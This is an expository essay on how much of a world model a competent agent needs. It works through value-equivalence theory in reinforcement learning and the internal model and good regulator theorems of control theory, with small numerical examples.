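# How much of a world model competence requires: value-equivalent and decision-sufficient models

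## Models, values and the question of how much an agent must know

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In this field, a model is anything that predicts the results of the agent's actions. Some capable agents learn a detailed model and plan with it, while others have no component that their designers would call a model. Every agent that acts well must have some information about its surroundings, but theorists disagree about how much it needs and whether that information has to be a model.

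A robot carries parcels from the mail room of an office building to a desk at the far end. Its success depends on where the desk is, which routes lead there and how often each route is clear, but not on what the pictures along the walls show. Yet the pictures may fill much of the robot's camera image, and a model that had to predict the whole next image would use much of its capacity on them. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* makes the same point with a driver who only has to decide whether to stop at a red light: the usual ways of learning a model cannot separate what matters to that decision from everything else in view.

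What is relevant depends on the task. If the robot is told to leave the parcel under the seascape, that picture becomes relevant. *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019) reports an experiment in which a robot shared a space with other agents, had to handle objects on tables, and learned a reduced model for each goal. All the goals concerned the tables, so the models left out obstacles in one distant quarter of the space. The robot's model also left out the other agents when they could not move the objects. When they could, it kept one agent, which was holding a green object, because that agent's state helped to predict where the objects would go.

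### The basic definitions, with one value worked by hand

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, rewards $r(s,a)$, a transition kernel $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and action $a$. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$.

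A smaller version of the building has two states, the mail room $M$ and the desk $D$. In the mail room the robot can take the corridor, which gets it to the desk with probability 0.75, or the lift, which gets it there with probability 0.25. If the attempt fails, the robot is still in the mail room one step later. At the desk it has a single action, which hands over the parcel for a reward of 8 and returns the robot to the mail room. No other action earns a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.8.

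A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the corridor" is one. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid \text{start in } s\,]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps from now. Nobody has to add up the infinite series. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, so for the corridor policy

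$$v(D) = 8 + 0.8\,v(M), \qquad v(M) = 0.8\,[\,0.75\,v(D) + 0.25\,v(M)\,].$$

The equation for the mail room simplifies to $v(M) = 0.75\,v(D)$. Putting that into the equation for the desk gives $v(D) = 8 + 0.6\,v(D)$, so $v(D) = 20$ and $v(M) = 15$.

The Bellman operator turns the same relation into an update. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and replaces each entry by expected reward plus discounted next value:

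$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi,\, S' \sim p}\,[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,]$$

If both states start at zero, the first application gives 0 for the mail room and 8 for the desk. The second gives 4.8 and 8, and the third gives 5.76 and 11.84. The numbers converge to 15 and 20 from any starting guess.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as the pair $(r, p)$. The pair may be the true one or an approximation, and together with $\gamma$ it is all that the Bellman operator needs. Planning means working out what to do from a model, without further experience. A robot that has the model can price the lift without ever riding it: one attempt by lift, followed by the corridor ever after, is worth $0.8\,(0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 15) = 13$, which is less than 15, so the corridor policy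 stands. Value iteration, a standard planning method, builds the comparison into the update by always assuming the best next action:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

Starting from $Q_0 = r$, a single round gives the corridor a value of 4.8 and the lift a value of 1.6. The ranking is already right, though both values are far too low.

The robot starts without knowing $r$ and $p$. In model-based learning, it estimates them, for instance by counting how often the corridor is clear, and then plans with the estimates. In model-free learning, it keeps only an action value $q(s,a)$ for each choice and corrects it after every trial. Suppose its current value is 10 for the corridor and 20 for the desk. It tries the corridor and reaches the desk, an outcome worth $0.8 \times 20 = 16$. With a step size of 0.1, the corridor's value moves a tenth of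 the way there, to 10.6. With enough trials of both routes and a step size that shrinks over time, the values settle at 15 for the corridor, 13 for the lift and 20 for the desk. The robot then acts optimally by choosing the route with the higher value, without ever storing the probability 0.75.

Adding ten pictures back to the model, each either straight or crooked, gives 1,024 arrangements and 2,048 states. The full transition kernel grows from 6 entries to about 6.3 million. If the pictures affect neither the routes nor the reward, every mail-room state under the corridor policy is still worth 15 and every desk state 20, so a model without the pictures loses nothing for this errand.

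The phrase "world model" is also used more loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, finds that computer-vision researchers often use it for video generators, and that people who build language-model agents use it for simulations in text. Even reinforcement learning theorists use it differently. Grimm and colleagues include the rewards in the model, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for an approximation, within a bounded error, of the transition kernel alone.

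### Useful, sufficient, necessary

People often conflate three claims about world models: that a model is useful for competence, that it is sufficient, and that it is necessary.

A model is useful if it gives an agent some advantage. The planning robot worked out the lift's value without riding it, and if the recipient moved to another desk, it could make a new plan instead of relearning its values by trial and error. Richens and colleagues cite similar advantages, including less need for experience and easier transfer to new tasks, but they also note that a model-based agent can perform only as well as its model allows. These advantages do not rule out a competent agent that has no model.

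A model is sufficient for a task if an agent that plans with it will act well, which depends on the planner as well as the environment. In *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), Farahmand treats a planner as a function that takes in a model and returns a policy, and some of the dynamics may be irrelevant to that function. His extreme case is a planner whose value functions are all constant. If every state has the same value, it doesn't matter where an action leads, so a very inaccurate transition kernel works as well as the true one. According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a wrong prediction does no harm to an agent that uses its model only to predict values, as long as the predicted value is right, but a slight error can be disastrous where value changes sharply from one state to the next. For example, a robot can move safely through a building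 while being wrong about every picture on the walls, but it can fall if it misplaces the top of a staircase by a few centimetres.

If a model is necessary for a given standard of performance, then every agent that meets the standard has one, even if its designers never set out to build one. Establishing this takes a proof that covers all such agents. Evidence that model-based robots do well is not enough, however strong it is, because other robots might do as well without a model. Richens and colleagues offer a proof for agents whose regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance, stays within a bound across a wide set of goals. It assumes nothing about the agent's training or design.

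The distinction removes some of the apparent conflict in the literature. Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified model is sufficient for a planner that uses it in a stated way. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's competence across a broad range of goals is enough to determine the transition probabilities, which makes knowledge of them necessary for that range. A robot that delivers parcels perfectly without knowing about the pictures is consistent with both results. For any one set of tasks, a sufficiency result gives an upper bound on what competence requires, and a necessity result gives a lower bound. The remaining disagreement is about how far apart these bounds are for the tasks people care about.

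### Three senses of having a model

"The agent has a model" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the agent uses a model to plan, that its internal states hold one, or only that an observer could compute one from the agent's policy.

The robot that compared 13 with 15 was using a model to plan, but an agent can have a model without planning with it. Chu and colleagues distinguish the model from the planner and the policy, and they treat use inside a control loop as a separate property. For example, a weather emulator can be a good world model with no planner attached.

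To find out what a network represents internally, researchers study its activations, the numbers its units compute as it runs. They fit a map from the activations to features of the environment, such as the positions of pieces on a game board, then alter the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that such work usually recovers a representation of the current state, which is less than a model in the sense of a transition kernel. For example, a robot could encode its exact position without encoding what would happen if it took the lift.

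The model-free robot illustrates the remaining sense. It never stored the probability that the corridor is clear, but anyone who knows the rewards and the discount factor can take its figures, write $15 = 0.8\,[\,20p + 15(1-p)\,]$, and solve for $p = 0.75$. The same step for the lift gives 0.25. One equation is enough only because an attempt can end in just two places; with three or more, it would not determine the probabilities. The policy alone reveals much less. Seeing the robot take the corridor tells an observer only that the corridor is clear at least as often as the lift. Richens and colleagues get further by studying agents that accept many different goals. Their procedure gives the agent one goal after another, records where its choice switches, and estimates the transition probabilities from the switches.

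A world model exists in the policy in the sense that the policy determines it, but the agent does not necessarily plan with it. Since a network computes its policy from its activations, anything an observer can extract from the policy must also be present in the activations in some form, though perhaps not one that anybody could find by inspecting them. The reverse does not hold, because an agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its behaviour would then reveal little of that model.

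### Three answers, and where they part

The minimal answer is that an agent's model has to be right only about what matters to its decisions. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called fitting a full probabilistic model "an overkill". Grimm and colleagues later made the idea a general principle, called value equivalence. A related idea in control theory, the internal model principle, is that a controller must reproduce only the persistent part of the disturbances it cancels.

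Richens and colleagues argue that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must model nearly the whole environment. Their theorem bounds the error in the model that an observer can extract from the agent, and the bound tightens as the agent fails less often or completes longer sequences of sub-goals.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the classic statement of the view that a good policy needs no model in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues recount it, he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action. They grant that model-free agents that can generalize across many tasks have largely confirmed his view, but cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway.

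Part of the quarrel with Brooks is about the senses of "having". He denied that an agent must learn explicit representations, and a theorem about what an observer could compute from a policy does not contradict him on that. There is also some common ground at the narrow end. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Beyond that, the views part on these points:

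- How quickly added tasks narrow the set of adequate models. A robot with more errands has to get more of the building right, but it is open whether any realistic list of errands takes in the pictures.
- Whether leaving things out helps learning. A model with limited capacity may do better without the pictures, or it may learn more from predicting whole images than from a reward that arrives once per delivery.
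- How a lean model fares away from familiar behaviour. If the robot has nearly always taken the corridor, its model may be accurate there and worthless for the lift.
- What happens to the variables a model omits. A robot whose model contains no pictures cannot foresee that a short cut will knock one off the wall.
- Whether the model must include the agent's own reward process, the mechanism that turns events into reward. If a scanner at the desk logs each delivery, the robot might need to predict only where the parcel ends up, or it might need to predict the scanner as well.

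## What the internal model principle forces into a controller

Control theorists answered a narrow version of the question in the 1970s with the internal model principle. They study devices such as thermostats and autopilots, which hold a quantity at a target while outside influences push it away. The principle applies to controllers that do this perfectly and reliably.

The plant is the system being controlled, such as a heated room. The exosystem generates the disturbances and the target. It is autonomous, meaning it runs by its own rule and the controller cannot affect it. The error is the gap between the plant's output and the target, and an error-feedback controller measures this gap and acts on it. A linear exosystem produces sums of simple patterns called modes, such as a constant, an oscillation at a fixed frequency or an exponential decay. A mode is persistent if it does not die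 away.

Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, studied the case where the plant and exosystem are both linear. If a controller robustly drives the error to zero by feedback, meaning that it still does so after small changes in the plant's parameters, it must contain a copy of the exosystem's persistent modes.

### A room with a constant source of heat

Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, $u$ the heat that a controller adds (negative for cooling) and $d$ the heat from a machine in the room. With a dot for the rate of change over time,

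$$\dot{x} = -x + u + d.$$

The term $-x$ stands for heat that leaks out faster as the room warms. The machine's output is constant at $d = 1$, so without control the room settles one degree too warm.

A proportional controller responds only to the current error. With $u = -9x$ the equation becomes $\dot{x} = -10x + 1$, and the room settles at $x = 0.1$. The error cannot settle at zero, because at zero error the controller would stop cooling and the machine would warm the room again. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 cuts the error to 0.01 but doesn't remove it. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says that in general error feedback alone achieves accuracy only with high gain.

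An integrator removes the error. It is a quantity $z$ that adds up the error over time:

$$\dot{z} = x, \qquad u = -9x - 16z.$$

Since $z$ stops changing only when $x = 0$, the room can settle only at the target. To check that it does settle, differentiate the room's equation, which gives

$$\ddot{x} + 10\dot{x} + 16x = \dot{d} = 0.$$

Its solutions decay as $e^{-2t}$ and $e^{-8t}$. The value of $z$ settles at 1/16, and the controller then removes heat at a rate of exactly 1.

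At zero error the integrator obeys $\dot{z} = 0$, and the machine's heat obeys $\dot{d} = 0$. The integrator is a model in the sense that it copies the rule "$d$ does not change". The designer did not have to build the value $d = 1$ into the controller. If somebody turns the machine up to 2, the error returns, then dies away as $z$ moves to 2/16.

If robustness weren't required, an engineer who knows that $d = 1$ could set $u = -9x - 1$ and get zero error without an integrator. But if the cooler wears out and delivers only 80% of what the controller commands, the equation becomes $\dot{x} = -8.2x + 0.2$, and the room settles about 0.024 degrees too warm. With the integrator, $z$ rises to 1/12.8 to make up for the wear, and the error still goes to zero.

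### Disturbances that oscillate or fade

Now let the machine alternately warm and cool the room, with $d = \sin 2t$. The integrator is no longer enough. The right-hand side of its equation is now $2\cos 2t$ instead of zero, and the temperature keeps swinging by about 0.086 degrees either side of the target. To stop this, the controller needs a component that can swing at the same frequency by itself:

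$$\ddot{q} + 4q = x, \qquad u = -9x - 10\dot{q}.$$

At zero error, $\ddot{q} = -4q$, and the solutions are oscillations at the machine's own frequency. The disturbance obeys the same rule, $\ddot{d} + 4d = 0$, so it drops out when the equations are combined:

$$\dddot{x} + 10\ddot{x} + 14\dot{x} + 40x = 0.$$

Every solution of this equation dies away. But if the designer tunes the oscillator to a frequency of 2.1 instead of 2, an error of about 0.019 remains, a fifth of what proportional control alone would leave. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) states the general point that the part of the controller that holds the model tolerates only rather specific perturbations, because its copy has to be exact.

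A controller needs no model of a disturbance that fades. If a hot pan adds $d = e^{-t}$, proportional control leaves an error that approaches $e^{-t}/9$, which decays to zero. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) states that a robust controller must include all the unstable dynamics of the signal generator, where "unstable" covers constants and steady oscillations as well as signals that grow.

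For a broad class of linear systems with $p$ outputs, *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) states that the controller must contain $p$ copies of the exosystem's dynamics.

### What the controller can leave out

The integrator works equally well whether the constant heat comes from a machine, an oven or a neighbour's radiator. In this theory, the environment is a placeholder for the disturbances that the controller has to cancel. Wonham called it a "convenient fiction", as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues recall in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). The design doesn't have to include the disturbance's size or timing either, since the controller picks them up from its errors.

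The controller can also leave out most of the plant. Suppose the room's equation is $\dot{x} = -ax + bu + d$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown. The same integrator controller, with the same gains, brings the error to zero whenever $b > 0$ and $a > -9b$. The designer has to know that an order to cool does not heat the room, and needs a rough bound on how unstable the room is, but doesn't need the values of $a$ and $b$. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2014) divides the designer's work into building the exosystem's dynamics into the controller and stabilizing the loop. The designer needs knowledge of the plant mainly for the second task.

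This division depends on linearity. In the usual definition of robustness, the plant's parameters may shift while the exosystem's stay fixed. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) argues that the division loses its meaning for nonlinear systems in general, where the plant and exosystem together determine the signals the controller must reproduce.

At least in the linear case, the regulation task determines what the controller must model. A constant disturbance requires an integrator, an oscillating one requires an oscillator, and one that fades requires nothing extra. An agent's tasks may determine the contents of its world model in the same way. The parcel robot would then not need to model the pictures on the walls, because, like the heat from the pan, they make no lasting difference to success. The analogy appeals to defenders of the minimal answer because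 the principle shows that the internal model is necessary as well as sufficient.

### The theorem without the differential equations

Wonham's 2018 note restates the principle using only sets and functions, which makes its assumptions easier to compare with an agent's situation. The exosystem, controller and plant have a finite set of joint states. A function $\alpha$ takes each joint state to the next, and a function $\gamma$ picks out the controller's part of it. The theorem has four conditions:

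- Internal stability: from any starting point, the whole system ends up in a set that contains exactly one joint state for each state of the exosystem.
- Perfect regulation: the error is zero throughout that set.
- Error feedback: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
- Detectability: any two exosystem states eventually lead to different controller states.

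The argument is short. By the error feedback condition, there is a function $\alpha_C$ that advances the controller by itself while the error is zero, so that

$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x)).$$

If two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases forever, which detectability rules out. Each exosystem state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's motion is a faithful copy of the exosystem's. Likewise, in the heated room, $z = d/16$ at zero error, so $z$ determines $d$.

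Wonham also gives a version for robust regulation. If regulation stays perfect under a rich enough set of changes to the exosystem and the plant, the error feedback condition follows and no longer has to be assumed.

Baltieri and colleagues examine a closely related version and object to two of its assumptions. They consider it a strong demand that the controller run by itself at zero error. They also find it hard to justify assuming that, once the system has settled, each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without the second assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. But their definition allows a model to merge states, so the model may be very coarse.

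### Where agents differ from thermostats

A controller that meets Wonham's conditions takes in no information while it is succeeding, because it already generates the pattern of the disturbance and outputs the opposite. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers don't work this way. If there is noise and the target includes some margin for error, the controller has to keep reacting to its input to stay within the margin. The parcel robot also needs feedback, since one corridor attempt in four fails and it has to notice when that happens.

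The theorem also does not allow for randomness. If a coin toss determined when the machine in the heated room switched on and off, no deterministic component could stay synchronized with it unaided. Environments in reinforcement learning are usually random, and a planner needs to know the probabilities of different outcomes, which do not appear in the theorem.

The copy is also limited to the good states, those in which regulation has already succeeded. The principle implies nothing about what the controller models when the error is large, or about how it gets back to the target. This matters for an agent such as the parcel robot, which spends most of its time getting to a good state.

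The most important difference for world models is that a transition kernel also covers the results of actions, even those the agent never takes. The controller's copy describes only how the exosystem changes by itself, since the controller cannot affect it. In control theory, knowledge of what actions do is knowledge of the plant, and the heated room example shows how little of it a linear controller needs.

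Even the link between controller and exosystem may be only a correlation. Two pendulums of equal length in different cities can swing in step for hours, each matching the other's motion exactly, though pushing one has no effect on the other. In the heated room the link is causal, because a change in $d$ causes an error, which changes $z$. But this link operates only when the error is not zero, and the theorem does not apply in that case. Imran Thobani has argued that the conditions are loose enough for almost anything that keeps time to qualify as a model.

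The internal model principle proves that a task can determine what a model must contain, but only for one special kind of task. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a "primitive" intelligence, and he leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a more sweeping claim a few years earlier in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, the system is in a random state $S$, the regulator responds with $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter.

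Suppose the regulator sometimes responds differently to the same system state, and the different responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can randomize only between responses with the same outcome, and the simplest optimal one doesn't randomize at all. Its response is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$, and Conant and Ashby call this a model.

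That is much weaker than the title suggests because the function $h$ may be constant, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out. If a cellar stays at one temperature whatever the weather as long as the heating is off, the best regulator always leaves the heating off, so its output carries no information about the weather. Even when $h$ is informative, it only specifies responses and doesn't describe how the system changes. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but considered them unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth later proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.

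Conant and Ashby also concluded that regulation by error can never be perfect. For example, a cow's blood has to cool before the temperature centre in its brain can react to the error, whereas sensors in the skin give advance warning. Their conclusion holds for disturbances that keep changing unpredictably, but not in the long run for a disturbance that follows a fixed rule, because the integrator brings the error to zero after a few early mistakes.

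*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that does cover every good regulator. The paper calls an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then assign each internal state of the agent a "belief", which consists of the environment states that can occur alongside that internal state within the set. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently with what the agent does and senses.

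This generality allows the model to be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which needs only one internal state to do its job, so its "belief" never changes. Wonham's theorem excludes such cases through its detectability condition, since a controller with only one state cannot distinguish between two states of the exosystem.

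## Value-equivalent models

The minimal answer is that a model has to be right only about what matters to the agent's decisions. In reinforcement learning, this idea began as a training method and later led to theorems about which models are good enough for planning.

### Value-aware model learning

An agent usually learns its transition kernel by maximum likelihood. It picks the kernel that makes the observed transitions most probable, out of all the kernels it can represent. This calculation doesn't use rewards, values or policies, so the parcel robot would be penalized for errors about the pictures on the walls as well as errors about the corridor.

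Farahmand and colleagues proposed a loss that takes account of value. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a value function $v$, the error of a learned kernel $\tilde{p}$ is

$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \big[\,p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde{p}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big]\, v(s')\Big|.$$

For the parcel robot, the desk was worth 20 and the mail room 15. A model that puts the corridor's chance of success at 0.70 instead of 0.75 has an error of $0.05 \times (20 - 15) = 0.25$. A model that scrambles the pictures but gets the corridor's chance of success right has an error of zero. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general rule that the loss treats any two next states of equal value as equivalent.

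The formula requires a value function, which the agent doesn't have at the start. The 2017 method therefore chooses a family of candidate functions and minimizes the largest error that any of them produces. A later version uses the agent's current estimate of the value function and refits the model as the estimate changes.

With deep neural networks, the method at first did worse than its theory suggested. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why and proposed a different loss. Like ordinary squared error, it measures the distance between the predicted and actual next states, but it gives more weight to errors in directions where the estimated value changes steeply.

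### Models that give the same updates

In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues asked which models are as good as the true one for a given use. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to each state. A model $\tilde{m} = (\tilde{r}, \tilde{p})$ is value equivalent (VE) to the environment for these sets if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

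where $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator computed from the model. In words, if a planner starts from any guess in $\mathcal{V}$ and makes one update for any policy in $\Pi$, the model gives exactly the numbers that the true environment would give.

If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true environment qualifies. The definition is therefore useful only if a planner can work with smaller sets. Grimm and colleagues describe two situations in which it can.

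Suppose that, in a given environment, updating any function in some collection, for any policy, always produces another function in the same collection. A planner that starts inside the collection then never leaves it, so a model that gives the correct updates for those functions leads to the same solution as the true environment.

The other depends on the agent. Many agents compute values as a weighted sum of fixed features. Expected next value is linear in the value function, so a model that correctly predicts the expected value of each feature at the next step also gives the correct expected next value for every value function the agent can represent. For example, if an agent stores only one value for each floor of a building, two models with the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between floors are interchangeable for it, even if they differ on which room the agent ends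 up in.

### How maximum likelihood can miss an adequate model

If an agent can represent the true kernel and has enough data, maximum likelihood will find it, and the true kernel is value equivalent for every choice of sets. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the agent's capacity is too small to represent the true kernel, maximum likelihood may pick a model that isn't value equivalent even though the agent could have represented one that is.

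One of their examples has three states, which could be a robot's charging dock and two side rooms, east and west. The robot earns 1 whenever it ends a step at the dock. From either side room, every action takes it back to the dock. At the dock it chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, with these chances of where it will be one step later:

| | Dock | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, true | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
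| $b$, true | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $a$, maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $b$, maximum likelihood | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $a$, value equivalent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b$, value equivalent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The robot does best by staying at the dock as often as possible, so $a$ is the better action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the dock is worth about 6.55 if the robot always chooses $a$ and 6.10 if it always chooses $b$.

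The robot's model has one parameter per action, the probability of going east, and splits the remaining probability equally between the dock and the west room. Maximum likelihood gets the probability of going east exactly right, but the equal split puts $a$'s probability of staying at the dock at 0.3, and a planner using this model chooses $b$. More data wouldn't help, because this is already the model's best fit.

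With the chance of going east under $a$ set to zero, the same one-number model gives the right chance of staying. It is badly wrong about the side rooms, but both lead straight back to the dock and always have the same value. The model therefore gives the correct value for every policy.

In another version of the example, $a$ keeps the robot at the dock with probability 0.6. No one-number model can match this, because the equal split limits that probability to at most 0.5. The closest model still ranks $a$ above $b$, while maximum likelihood again leads to $b$.

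### From one update to the final value

Value equivalence requires each single update to be right, which is more than a planner needs if it cares only about the values at the end. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement by comparing the results after $k$ updates. The order-$k$ class is

$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) = \{\tilde{m} : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}\},$$

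and the original definition is the case $k = 1$.

A model can satisfy the condition for $k = 2$ while being wrong about every step. Suppose a patrol robot alternates between rooms A and B and earns 1 each time it leaves A, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the model, the robot never moves but earns $1/1.9 \approx 0.526$ per step in A and $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.474$ per step in B. One update for room A gives $1 + 0.9\,v(B)$ in the true environment and $0.526 + 0.9\,v(A)$ in the model. These values usually differ, but two updates give $1 + 0.81\,v(A)$ in both. Grimm and colleagues use such models, which they call false rings, in several of their proofs.

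The patrol model is also right after four or six updates, but wrong after three. In general, if $\mathcal{V}$ is closed under the environment's updates, a model that is right after $k$ updates is right after any multiple of $k$. As the number of updates grows without limit, the starting guess stops mattering and only the value functions remain. A model is properly value equivalent (PVE) for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

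$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde{m} : \tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}.$$

The false patrol model qualifies because it gives A a value of 5.26 and B a value of 4.74, the same values as in the true environment. This definition doesn't require choosing a set of functions, because each policy has exactly one value function. It is also the least demanding definition in the family, because for a closed set of functions, every order-$k$ class lies inside the PVE class for the same policies.

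A model is proper value equivalent (PVE) for a policy exactly when one Bellman update with the model leaves the policy's true value function unchanged, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi$. An agent can use the distance the update moves $v_\pi$ as a training loss.

This looks circular, since the agent needs $v_\pi$ to train the model it will use to compute $v_\pi$. Grimm and colleagues note that planners usually reach a value function through a series of improving estimates, and they prove that an agent can train the model on those estimates as long as the estimates approach $v_\pi$. They also argue, with some simplifications, that the game-playing program MuZero minimizes an upper bound on such a loss, though only for the policy that generates its data.

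### Why a PVE model is enough for planning

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is PVE for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

The proof is short. Let $\tilde{\pi}$ be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the model, and let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the environment. In every state,

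$$v_{\tilde{\pi}} = \tilde{v}_{\tilde{\pi}} \ \ge\ \tilde{v}_{\pi^*} = v_{\pi^*}.$$

The two equalities hold because the model gives both policies their correct values, and the inequality holds because $\tilde{\pi}$ is the best policy in the model. So $\tilde{\pi}$ is at least as good as the best policy in the environment. The argument also covers an optimal policy that randomizes, because it only mixes actions that optimal deterministic policies could take.

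The proof allows the model to be wrong about what happens. Consider a robot that is either far from its goal or near it. Near the goal, its only option is to stay there, and it receives a reward of 1 per step. Far from the goal, it receives no reward and can either wait, which leaves it where it is, or go, which moves it near the goal in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, being near is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. Being far is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ if the robot goes and 0 if it waits forever.

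Now take a model in which going leaves the robot far away but gives a reward of 0.9 each time. Going forever is then worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, and waiting is still worth 0. Although the robot never arrives in this model, the model assigns both deterministic policies their correct values, and a planner that uses it will choose going.

The model gives the wrong value for a policy that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to go. In the environment, this policy is worth about 8.18 from far away, because the robot soon tosses heads and then collects its full reward at the goal. In the model, it is worth 4.5. Grimm and colleagues also show, with a different example, that the class of models that are PVE for all deterministic policies can be larger than the class that is PVE for all policies. Both classes are sufficient for optimal planning. They suggest that an agent with limited capacity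 should aim for the larger class, since it is more likely to contain a model that the agent can represent.

They also argue that, without further information about the environment or the agent, this is the largest value-equivalence class that guarantees optimal planning. If the requirement leaves out even one deterministic policy, that policy might be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it. In the robot example, suppose the requirement leaves out the policy of going. A model in which going has a reward of −1 and leads nowhere still meets the weaker requirement, because it gives the right value for waiting, but a planner that uses it will leave the robot waiting forever.

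The claim is only about guarantees, so a model outside the class may still happen to plan perfectly. In some environments, the remaining policies also constrain the model enough to determine the missing policy's value.

### Models that are only approximately right

Learned models almost never satisfy these equations exactly. Until 2022, the theory guaranteed good performance only for models that are exactly PVE for all deterministic policies. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, replace the equalities with a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

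$$\|\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v - \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest gap in any state.

Suppose first that a model estimates the value of every policy to within $\varepsilon$. It can undervalue the best policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and overvalue the policy the planner picks by at most $\varepsilon$, so the planner's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best.

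An agent can usually check only a limited number of updates, and errors in the updates build up. If each block of $k$ updates adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and discounting shrinks earlier errors by a factor of $\gamma^k$ per block, the total is at most $\varepsilon + \gamma^k\varepsilon + \gamma^{2k}\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. The value functions used in training are also estimates. If each is within $\delta$ of the truth, the bound becomes

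$$\|v^* - v_{\tilde{\pi}}\| \ \le\ \frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \delta)}{1 - \gamma^k},$$

where $v^*$ is the optimal value function and $\tilde{\pi}$ is any policy that is optimal in the model.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, one-step updates accurate to 0.1 and exact value functions, the bound is 2, which is informative for the robot because its values range from 0 to 10. If the value estimates may be off by 0.5, the bound rises to 20, which rules nothing out. Checking ten updates at a time reduces the effect of poor value estimates, because $0.9^{10}$ is only about 0.35. With the same value error and ten-step updates accurate to 0.1, the bound is about 1.4. But that accuracy is harder to achieve, since errors of 0.1 per step can add up to 0.65 over ten steps.

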